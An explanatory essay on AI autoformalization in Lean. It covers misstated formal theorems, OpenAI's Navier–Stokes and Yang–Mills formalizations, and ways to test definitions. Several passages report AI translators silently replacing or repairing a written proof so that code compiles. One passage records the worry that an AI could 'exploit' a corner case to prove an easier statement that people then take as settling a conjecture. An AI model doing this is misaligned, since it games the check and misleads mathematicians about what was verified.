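The risk is greatest when an AI system translates a statement without its proof. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, separates this task from translating a proof, because a statement alone gives Lean no proof to check. Lean checks only that the text makes grammatical sense, for instance that it doesn't add a number to a theorem. The reader must judge whether the translation is faithful to the original's mathematical meaning.

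### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns whole numbers a, b and c greater than 0. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In his Xena post, Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. With a shorter name, it is:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers. In Lean, ℕ starts at 0, so a, b and c can all be 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean accepts the definition anyway, because a false statement is still a statement. It also accepts a short disproof:

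```lean
theorem not_fermat : ¬ Fermat :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". The proof assumes `Fermat`, calls the assumption `h`, and applies it to the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 3. The tactic `norm_num` does the arithmetic, confirming first that 3 ≥ 3 and then that 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which contradicts `h`.

Adding `a > 0 → b > 0 →` after `n ≥ 3 →` repairs the definition. The definition needs no condition on c, because aⁿ + bⁿ is then positive and cannot equal 0ⁿ.

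Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean would spot this mistake. It is also fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the false version, and a team that tried would soon find out why. But `not_fermat` is a valid formal proof, and its name suggests that somebody has refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody would believe that about such a famous theorem, but if the conjecture were obscure, people might well take the disproof seriously and reject a correct written proof because of it.

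### Ways to state the wrong theorem

A misstatement can be false, like Buzzard's, or true but much too easy to prove. The table gives a small example of each common mistake.

| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong range of variables | Fermat's Last Theorem with 0 allowed | a true theorem becomes false |
| Contradictory assumptions | "If x is a natural number and 0 < x < 1, then x² > x" | true, but only because there is no such x |
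| Overlooked convention | "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" | false in ordinary mathematics, true in Lean |
| Altered definition | "Infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2", where "prime" means any odd number above 1 | a famous conjecture becomes trivial |
| Weaker theorem | Fermat's Last Theorem for n = 4 only | true, but Fermat himself could prove it |

One wrong type can make a theorem's assumptions contradictory. Suppose an author claims that x² ≥ x for every real number x strictly between 0 and 1. The claim is false, since (½)² is ¼, which is less than ½. But if the author types ℕ (the natural numbers) instead of ℝ (the real numbers), no x satisfies the assumptions, and Lean will accept a proof that every such x has any property at all. Two conflicting assumptions are much harder to notice in a theorem with twenty technical ones.

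The example with 1/x depends on how proof assistants treat 1/0, which surprises most newcomers. Ordinary mathematics leaves 1/0 undefined, but proof assistants work more smoothly if every function has a value everywhere, so their designers fill the gaps with what programmers call junk values. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, note that Lean, Isabelle and Coq all set 1/0 to 0. This does not create a contradiction, because the usual rules of division require a nonzero denominator. For example, one may cancel x · (1/x) to 1 only after showing that x ≠ 0. But a statement can mention 1/x without requiring x ≠ 0, and then it also covers the case x = 0, which its author may not have considered.

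### Reading the Riemann hypothesis clause by clause

Here is Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, laid out with arrows. The notes after the double hyphens are not part of the definition, and Lean ignores them.

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=      -- the claim is that
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →       -- if zeta is 0 at a complex number s,
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →  -- which is not a negative even integer
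    s ≠ 1 →                          -- and is not 1 either,
    s.re = 1 / 2                     -- then the real part of s is one half
```

The line with ∃ ("there exists") excludes the negative even numbers, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Their real parts are −2, −4 and so on, so the formal statement would be false without this line. Because ℕ starts at 0 here, the first excluded number is −2. A reader who thinks ℕ starts at 1 would conclude that the list starts at −4 and that the definition is wrong.

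The `1 / 2` in the last line is also easy to misread. It means one half here because `s.re` is a real number, so Lean treats `1 / 2` as a real number too. For natural numbers, Lean's division rounds down, and `1 / 2` would be 0.

The line `s ≠ 1` corrects an oversight that Loeffler and Stoll call "somewhat embarrassing". The zeta function has no value at s = 1, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but Lean has to give it one. David Loeffler's first announced version of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean did not exclude this point. After Buzzard posted about the work on Twitter, he and Jordan Ellenberg realized that this might matter. If the value Lean gave happened to be 0, then 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal Riemann hypothesis would be false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes.

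Nobody knew the value, because nobody had chosen it. Mathlib builds the zeta function in steps, one of which is

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s).

Here Λ₀ is a function with a proper value everywhere. The next step multiplies Λ(s) by a factor that equals 1 at s = 1. When s = 1, the last fraction in the formula is 1/0, which Lean takes to be 0, so the zeta function's junk value at 1 is Λ₀(1) − 1. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that this equals

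½(γ − ln 4π) ≈ −0.98,

where γ ≈ 0.577 is a standard constant. Since this is not 0, the first version was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis after all, but only by luck. With the extra line in place, readers don't have to know any of this.

The same convention gives the zeta function its correct value of 0 at s = −2, −4, −6 and so on. The factor in the construction is a fraction whose denominator is the gamma function at s/2, which has no value at these points. Lean sets the denominator to 0 there, so the convention makes the fraction, and therefore the zeta function, 0. At s = 0 the convention would also give 0, but the true value is −½, so Mathlib defines that value separately.

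Readers can check that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function without following its construction, which is long and full of special cases. Away from s = 1, only one function is complex differentiable everywhere and equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is above 1. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` has both properties, so it must be the zeta function.

### What happens when Mathlib lacks the definitions

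The Riemann hypothesis takes five lines because Mathlib already contains the zeta function. The Hodge conjecture takes far more.

The Hodge conjecture is about which topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. Stating it requires the cycle class map, which assigns a topological feature to each smaller shape and is not yet in Mathlib. The formal statement Buzzard mentions is more than 10,000 lines long and is a proposed addition to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean. At a careful 100 lines an hour, someone would need more than 100 hours to read the statement and understand what a proof of it would establish.

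The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the groups from which one can build all finite groups, much as one builds whole numbers from primes. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a formal proof of it, which the company's AI agents wrote in 24 days and which has about 43.1 million lines. The list has

- the cyclic groups of prime order;
- the alternating groups on at least five symbols;
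- sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type;
- 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

The theorem takes a few lines of Lean, but those lines depend on the definitions of all the groups in the list. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib, so Axiom relied on Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so a definition cannot list them all, and a reader needs expertise to recognize the group from its definition. When Buzzard wrote his post in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

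### OpenAI's October papers

Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but is not the theorem in the paper. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem.

Buzzard writes that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but he also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. He does not explain how the two figures are related. Either way, the proportion is roughly one in eight, since 38 is 13% of 290 and 12% of 325.

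One of the 38 is a paper on Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture predicts that multiplicity, a number that measures how complicated a shape is near a point, cannot go down when one passes to a certain kind of larger ring. OpenAI's paper claims to prove the conjecture in full, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement but not the headline result. The corollary is also in OpenAI's folder of challenge files for comparator, so if someone ran comparator, it could report a perfect match with the corollary rather than with the full conjecture.

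A Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the same problem exists in the code for OpenAI's document on the homotopy hypothesis, which relates shapes to higher-dimensional algebra.

OpenAI did not claim otherwise. It supplied code with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. But people who later describe such a paper by saying "the proof is checked in Lean" could mislead readers. That is true of the corollary, but the code does not verify Lech's conjecture itself, so readers have to judge the written proof as they would any other. They have some reason to be careful, since OpenAI has already retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

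### Is a successful proof evidence for the statement?

Buzzard writes that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom correctly stated the classification of finite simple groups is that its code proves the statement. There is a good argument for this, although it sounds circular.

If someone had defined the Monster incorrectly, so that the real Monster was missing from the list, the formal classification would be false, because the Monster is a finite simple group. Nobody can prove a false statement in Lean unless Lean itself has a bug, so the proof shows that the list leaves nothing out. This is a strong test of 5,600 lines of definitions. It rules out Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem for the same reason.

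But the proof does not show that the list is free of extra entries. If the definition of one sporadic group were so loose that other groups also fitted it, the statement "every finite simple group is on the list" would still be true, but weaker than intended. If every simple group satisfied the definition, the theorem would be trivial. A successful proof is no evidence against mistakes like these, or against contradictory assumptions, from which any statement can be proved.

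How much a proof supports its statement also depends on how hard the intended theorem is. Suppose that out of 100 formal statements, 80 are faithful, 10 are accidentally false, and 10 are empty or too weak. The invented numbers below illustrate how an AI system might do on open problems and on theorems that already have a written proof to follow.

| Statements | Number | Proved, if they are open problems | Proved, if they are known theorems |
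|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 80 | 4 | 72 |
| False by accident | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty or too weak | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 12 | 81 |

For known theorems, a proof raises the chance that the formal statement is faithful from 80% to 89% (72 of 81). For open problems, a proof lowers the chance to 33% (4 of 12), because mistaken statements are much easier to prove than faithful ones. Buzzard's remark is therefore most convincing for results like the classification, where the AI agents had a long published proof to work from. If an AI system quickly proves a formal version of a famous open problem, a mistake in the formal statement is the first thing to suspect.

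Loeffler and Stoll gave a similar warning based on their experience with s = 1. They feared that an AI system might prove or disprove a much easier statement by "exploiting" a corner case, and that mathematicians would believe it had settled the conjecture.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of problem 124 in a public collection of Paul Erdős's problems. The mathematician Boris Alexeev had given it the formal statement from Formal Conjectures.

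The problem starts with a few whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, with each power used at most once.

The answer depends heavily on whether 1 counts as a power. In the formal version it did, as 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰, so there were three 1s to use. In order, the available numbers are

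1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

An old result called Brown's criterion applies to any list that starts with 1. If each later number is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, then one can build every whole number from the list. To check this for a number x in the list, take the powers of d that are smaller than x. If dᵐ is the first power that is not smaller, they add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

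Adding these up over all the chosen d gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The criterion therefore holds and the problem is solved.

In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors had also asked a harder question, which allows only powers above some chosen point and requires that the numbers d have no common factor. Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 3, 4, 7, 9. One cannot build 1 or 2 from it, so Brown's criterion does not apply. Aristotle's proof did not answer this harder question.

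The proof was correct and the formal statement matched its source, but Erdős had left out the extra conditions in some of his own descriptions of the problem. A formal statement can be faithful to its source and still miss the problem that experts care about. Somebody had to know the problem's history to notice the mismatch, and the very short solution was a good reason to look into that history.

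### How to test a definition

Reading the statement is still the main defence, and it works well when the statement is short. For a theorem like Fermat's, Commelin recommends checking all the definitions. A paranoid reader would also check the notation, since Lean lets authors give symbols new meanings. An even more paranoid one would look for invisible characters, which can make two different names look the same. Some intermediate statements in the Liquid Tensor Experiment do contain invisible characters, which the team used to trigger automation while keeping the text readable.

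Readers can save effort by relying on definitions that others have already reviewed. Mathlib's definitions are also tested through use, because many people use them for different purposes. If somebody defined "prime" so that 1 counted as a prime, the next person to prove unique factorization would fail, because 6 would equal both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. A definition written for a single AI-generated proof may never have been tested this way. Review can also miss problems. Loeffler knew the zeta function well and still overlooked s = 1, which other people noticed because he had published his version.

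When there are too many definitions to read, readers can test how they behave. Each of the Liquid Tensor Experiment's five example files tests one object in the main theorem. Commelin compares this to the saying that something that looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is a duck. One could test the definition of Ext groups, for example, by proving that Ext¹ has exactly two elements when both groups are the integers modulo 2.

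Such tests need to include cases that should fail. If "prime" is defined as any odd number above 1, then 3, 5, 7 and 11 all pass, but testing that 9 is *not* prime exposes the mistake. For the simple groups, one could prove that each of the 26 sporadic definitions describes just one group, that this group is simple, and that it has the known number of elements. That would address loose definitions, which Axiom's main proof cannot reveal. An author can guard against contradictory assumptions by giving one example, checked in Lean, that satisfies all of them.

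A finite number of tests can still miss something unless the tested properties determine the object completely, as they do for the zeta function. In that case, it doesn't matter how strange the construction is.

Another approach is to state the theorem twice in different terms. Gomes and Kontorovich, in *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, had written down a version that avoids the zeta function. They use the eta function,

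η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …,

and state that if η(s) = 0 and the real part of s is strictly between 0 and 1, then the real part is ½. This series has a sum whenever the real part of s is above 0, so there is no need to extend the function first. The point s = 1 and the trivial zeros lie outside the range, so there is no need to exclude them either.

The eta version can also be misstated. In the equation η(s) = (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ)ζ(s), the factor 1 − 2¹⁻ˢ is 0 at points such as 1 + 9.06i, so η is 0 there too. The statement would therefore have been false if its range had included real part 1. A Lean proof that the eta version and Mathlib's version are equivalent would show that neither contains an error the other avoids. Loeffler and Stoll had not attempted this in 2025.

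A proof that two statements are equivalent is evidence that they mean the same thing only if it does not rely on a proof of either one. In logic, any two true statements are equivalent, so once someone has proved both, Lean will accept a one-line proof that each implies the other, whatever the statements mean.

A formal statement may match its description in words only because of a theorem. A list of problems from AIM, the American Institute of Mathematics, has a comment describing the Riemann hypothesis as a claim about zeros with real part between 0 and 1, but its code uses Mathlib's definition, which has no such restriction. The two agree only because the zeta function has no zeros outside that range except the trivial ones. A reader who compares the comment with the code has to know this classical result.

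Finally, one can derive a consequence that is easier to read, as Lean users did when they derived Robin's inequality from the Riemann hypothesis. Robin's inequality is a good choice because it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, whereas a weaker consequence can miss errors in the formal statement. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem for n = 4 implies the cases n = 8 and n = 12, since every eighth or twelfth power is also a fourth power. Someone who tested a formal statement of the theorem by deriving only those two cases might not notice that it omitted n = 3.

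### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists use this theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, but nobody had shown that it makes mathematical sense. Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof before its release. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the Millennium Prize problem that the proof addresses.

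A theorem of this kind states that an object with certain properties exists. If the list of properties is too short, a simpler object may have them all. For example, a theory of particles that never interact satisfies the usual general axioms for a quantum field theory, and mathematicians have known how to construct such theories for decades. A theorem about Yang–Mills theory must therefore include properties that only Yang–Mills theory has. Choosing those properties depends on physics as much as on logic, and Lean cannot help with the choice.

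In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November, they had found that the original formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had then written stronger tests, and the submission had passed them.

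OpenAI's construction was therefore better than its formal statement. Without the committee, people might have accepted the claim because of a theorem that did not support it, or a critic might have noticed the weakness and dismissed a good construction. An expert in Lean who knew no physics could have confirmed every line of the original theorem and missed the problem, because finding it required knowing what distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from simpler related theories.

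This work took longer than it did for the Riemann hypothesis, where Mathlib already had the definition and the community needed only a day. The committee kept OpenAI's material private while it worked, and many people objected. Douglas and colleagues replied that their experience supported a short, fixed delay, so that a proof could be published with an account of what it does and does not establish. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on, an omission that no check of the formal statement would have revealed.

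However, they did not think a committee should set the policy it applies. Until physicists have discussed the matter openly, the five will release new material as it arrives. On 25 November they published everything of OpenAI's that they still held, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems. Anyone can now run the kernel on those proofs, but the committee has yet to assess whether the theorems proved are the ones OpenAI announced.

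## Does a checked formal proof show that the written argument was right?

If the formal statement matches the intended theorem and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true. The author's original argument may still be wrong, because a true theorem can have a flawed proof and Lean checks only the formal proof it receives.

The difference between checking a theorem and checking the written argument for it would have mattered to Heegner. When Baker and Stark solved the class number problem in 1966, they showed that his theorem was true but not that his argument was right, and Birch still had to go back to the paper to check it. If Heegner had been able to ask an AI system for a Lean proof of the theorem, the system might have used Baker's method, which is unrelated to his. His critics could then have accepted the theorem and still called his proof wrong. An author in that position loses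 credit, and other mathematicians don't bother to learn a method they believe is broken. Heegner's method was worth learning, and number theorists now use what they call Heegner points to study elliptic curves.

People may also make the opposite mistake of assuming that, because Lean has checked a theorem, it has checked the published proof. If that proof is wrong, they have wrongly accepted it, and anyone who uses one of its lemmas may inherit an error.

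### A wrong proof that turns into a right one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof relies on the claims that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative for these x.

Both claims are false at x = 0. The factor x − 1 is negative there, and (0 − 1)(0 + 1)² = −1, but p(0) = 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which gives (−1)² × 1 = 1. If p(x) did equal (x − 1)(x + 1)², the theorem would be false.

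Bastounis and his co-authors report what happened when a user gave this argument to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, and asked for it as a Lean proof that compiles. The chatbot returned a correct proof that used the right factorization. Such a proof can be as short as this:

```lean
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≥ -1) :
    x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 ≥ 0 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
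  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` confirms the factorization, `rw` substitutes it, and the last line multiplies a square by a number that is not negative. A translation that kept to the written proof would have needed this line instead:

```lean
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by ring
```

Lean would have rejected the original factorization, and the author would have learned of the mistake. An author who is told only that the code compiled may conclude that the original factorization was correct.

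In a second example from the same paper, the written proof is correct. The theorem is that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the trace of A² (the sum of the diagonal entries of A²) is not negative. The written proof changes coordinates so that A becomes diagonal, and the trace is then the sum of the squares of A's eigenvalues. The chatbot's Lean proof skips the change of coordinates and shows that the trace is the sum of the squares of A's entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the first method gives 9 + 1 = 10, and the second gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

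Both proofs are correct, but Lean has checked only the second. If the author had made a mistake in the change of coordinates, the chatbot's code would still have compiled.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. This is convenient for building a library, because people who use a theorem don't care how it was proved. But it also means that Lean's kernel does not distinguish a faithful translation of the written argument from a complete replacement.

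### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The company published a written paper and the code.

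Bastounis and his co-authors compared the two and found places where they differ. One is Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which solves the equation

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

on a square whose opposite edges are joined. The lemma limits the size of the solution φ in terms of F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are then

- in the paper, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄;
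- in Lean, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

Here C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F.

The extra derivatives come from splitting F into waves, each with a frequency k. Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that can be almost as small as 1/|k|, which requires one extra derivative. Three more are enough to add up the waves, because over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies the sum of 1/|k|² is infinite but the sum of 1/|k|³ is finite. The paper needs m + 1 + 3 = m + 4 derivatives in total. The Lean proof uses the sum of 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs m + 5.

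Lean's version is weaker. For a wave that repeats 1,000 times across the square, each extra derivative multiplies the size by 2π × 1,000, so Lean's bound is about 6,000 times looser, ignoring constants. The weaker bound evidently did not harm the formal proof, where F has derivatives of every order. The paper's derivative count also looks reasonable, since the sum it relies on is finite. But Lean has not checked that count, so a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 for a function with bounds on only m + 4 derivatives must check the written proof.

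The other, deeper difference is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must agree. One step bounds the effect of the pressure difference inside a region of radius R. The paper's bound depends only on R and on B, a measure of how large the velocity difference is there. Lean's bound also depends on A, which measures how sharply the velocity difference varies. A bound on A gives a bound on B but not the reverse, so the paper's bound does not follow from Lean's.

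The methods also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operations that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof needs only the easiest case of that theorem, which it combines with an inequality that introduces A. In one respect the Lean result is stronger than the paper's, because its bound holds at every moment rather than at almost every moment.

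Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They object that the code does not check these parts of the paper, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They predict that OpenAI's paper on the related Euler equations also differs substantially from its code, but they have made only a preliminary examination and give no example.

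They go too far, though, when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about the written one. Imagine 100 written proofs, of which 70 are correct, 20 are wrong proofs of true theorems and 10 are wrong proofs of false theorems. Requiring a formal proof of each theorem would rule out the last 10 and raise the share of correct written proofs from 70% to 78%. A formal proof is therefore some evidence that the written one is correct, and stronger evidence when the code visibly follows the paper's plan. But 20 of the remaining 90 written proofs would still be wrong.

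### Why translations drift

An AI system formalizing a written proof typically drafts Lean code, runs it, reads the errors and revises until Lean accepts the code. No step in this loop compares the code with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can finish only by replacing it with one that works.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often this happens. They took competition and textbook problems with written proofs and made 2,637 small edits. For example, if a proof went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 and then to x = 7, an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would keep the 16 and fail to compile. Seven AI models then translated the edited texts.

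Five of the models were general-purpose or designed to find proofs. When the edit changed a number or symbol in the proof, these five kept the change in an average of only 6.3% of the outputs that could be classified, and restored the original in the rest. The two models designed to translate proofs kept it more often, in 41.8% and 26.1% of such outputs. Given a proof that rewrote 4 as 5² instead of 2², one of them still wrote 2². The models also tended to fill in reasoning that the researchers had deleted.

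These figures probably overstate the problem for a careful user. Several of the models are small, and they were prompted to write code that compiles, not to preserve mistakes. The problems are also well known, so a model may reproduce the correct version from its training data. Still, Gui and colleagues are right that a model that repairs errors cannot expose them. A referee would want to know about the errors, even though someone who only wants a theorem would welcome the repairs.

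### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and his co-authors also prove a theorem about passages that refer to something that may not exist. They summarize it by saying that faithful AI autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

They imagine a textbook whose author lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ and picks one. The author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation "polynomial = 0" has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

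The equation x₁ + x₂ + n − 3 = 0 has solutions for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 but not for n = 4, so N = 4, r = 1/5, and both sides of the remark equal 36/25. But in the paper's own example, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, there is always the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the remark refers to a number N that does not exist. Lean still accepts a careless translation of the remark, because its function for the smallest member of a set returns the junk value 0 when the set is empty.

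They argue that a faithful translator must translate the passage if N exists and decline if it does not, so it must find out whether N exists. They show that no program can do this for every polynomial when k is at least 9, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem.

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case. Later work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed how to turn any program into a polynomial equation, with at most nine unknowns, that has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. In this setting, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. The device can test the inputs one at a time and will find such an input if there is one, but if the program stops on every input, the search never ends.

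Adding more alternations of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of N makes the question harder still, and no finite level of difficulty is enough for all versions. "Any computational problem" here means any problem that one can solve with some fixed number of successive limits, such as the halting problem, which needs one.

The proof depends on several strict requirements. The translator must

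- handle every polynomial and every level of difficulty;
- always answer, and never answer wrongly;
- decide from the text alone whether N exists.

Ordinary papers rarely call for anything like this. An author who defines N as the smallest number of some kind is expected to prove that such a number exists. If the proof is missing, a referee will ask for it, and a translator can too. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system built on this idea, in which students introduce, revise and clarify their arguments while the Lean version changes with them. A translator can also answer "I cannot tell", which the theorem does not allow.

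A more basic objection is that one can translate a claim without knowing whether it is true. A translator could write the remark in Lean as "there is a smallest such n, and the identity holds for it". This statement makes the author's hidden assumption explicit and is meaningful whether or not N exists. Only proving it requires settling whether N exists. Bastounis and his co-authors rule out this translation by treating a passage about a number that doesn't exist as untranslatable, which is a choice about what "faithful" means.

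The theorem therefore rules out a perfect automatic translator for all possible texts, a standard no referee could meet either. It gives little reason to think that a particular paper can't be translated faithfully. The everyday failures that Gui and colleagues measured have a simpler cause, which is what the models are asked to produce.

### What OpenAI and Lean's users have said

OpenAI does not seem to have replied to the paper. In *NavierStokesAndEuler*, it describes its code as formalizing the "results" in the two papers and lists the theorems, but it does not say that the code follows the papers' proofs line by line. Read that way, OpenAI's claim is accurate, and the differences are a warning to readers who took it to mean more. OpenAI could have prevented some confusion by listing where the code departs from the papers' proofs.

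Lean's users had been making similar points. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 definitions and theorems. According to the paper that Lean user Jack McCarthy was reading, the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Another user, Brian Nugent, looked at an algebraic geometry text and found that the system had succeeded only with results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had used other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful, and those systems had missed these problems.

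In the weeks after OpenAI's October release, several leading formalizers called for more care. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalize mathematics but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible, and warn of lasting damage if people do it badly. The four questions that Buzzard proposed on Xena in November all concern the theorem and the code. None is about whether the code follows the written proof, so good answers to all four would not settle whether that proof is right.

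The difference between a formal proof and the written argument matters more when the formal proof is published first. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a way that others can follow. Checking the code in Lean does not automatically show that the later write-up is correct.

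### Keeping a record of departures

Formalizers who work from a blueprint also depart from the written text, as the Flyspeck and Liquid Tensor teams did. But they knew what they had changed, because people matched each formal lemma to a written one and had to discuss any mismatch. Scholze learned exactly which steps of his manuscript had needed adjusting, so slides from Lean (2026) can describe his proof as verified "with only minor corrections". That description covers his written argument as well as the theorem.

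The Lean community's chat archive records a small example of a formal statement that differed from the intended one. In a project on the prime number theorem, an AI coding assistant translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) into Lean, but Lean treated 3/2 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 1. For n = 100, the term was therefore 100 instead of 1,000. The code compiled and looked right, and the reviewer accepted it. Somebody later noticed the error, and the team corrected the statement, removed the proof of the wrong version and opened a new task for the intended one.

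Some researchers are trying to build such record-keeping into the software. *ProofFlow* (2025) splits a written proof into lemmas, notes which depend on which, and formalizes them one by one. This preserves the proof's structure, but ProofFlow kept only 26.1% of the edits in the tests by Gui and colleagues, so structure alone is not enough. *FaithSieve* (2026) has an AI checker compare each Lean statement with the written step it is supposed to certify. The checker rejects a statement that reverses an implication or assumes what it should prove, even if the statement scores well otherwise.

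Mao and colleagues set stricter rules for their system, Pistis. It must divide the written proof into steps of one claim each, leaving nothing out. Each step needs a faithful Lean counterpart, the counterparts must follow the original order, and every theorem the author cites must already be present when a step uses it. A script checks some of these rules, and a human expert checks the rest. The system first writes all the Lean steps with `sorry` in place of each proof, then tries to prove them one at a time without altering them.

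In a test on 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, Pistis found 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the modern edition used. In one, the text cuts a line in half but cites Proposition 9, which is about cutting an angle in half, instead of Proposition 10. Ordinary proof search would have found some way to halve the line without revealing the error. Pistis also refuted an AI-written proof about isosceles triangles by showing that an angle assumed to be a right angle need not be one.

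This is much closer to what a referee does, but so far it works only for elementary geometry and still needs someone to judge whether each step matches. Mao and his co-authors think a formal proof can't be completely faithful to a written one, because it has to include steps that the written proof leaves out. An author mainly needs someone to mark the added steps.

### How authors check their own papers

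Authors are well placed to do this marking because they know what they meant. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how a group of analysts began doing so. Mitchell Taylor took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and claims to have been probably the worst student in it, but about 10 hours of classes were enough for Taylor to check later that AI systems had formalized Taylor's papers correctly. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested using AI to write the code, and within a month they had two joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same.

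Other authors are starting with less preparation. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a programming languages student with little proof assistant experience describes asking Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize the student's own published paper.

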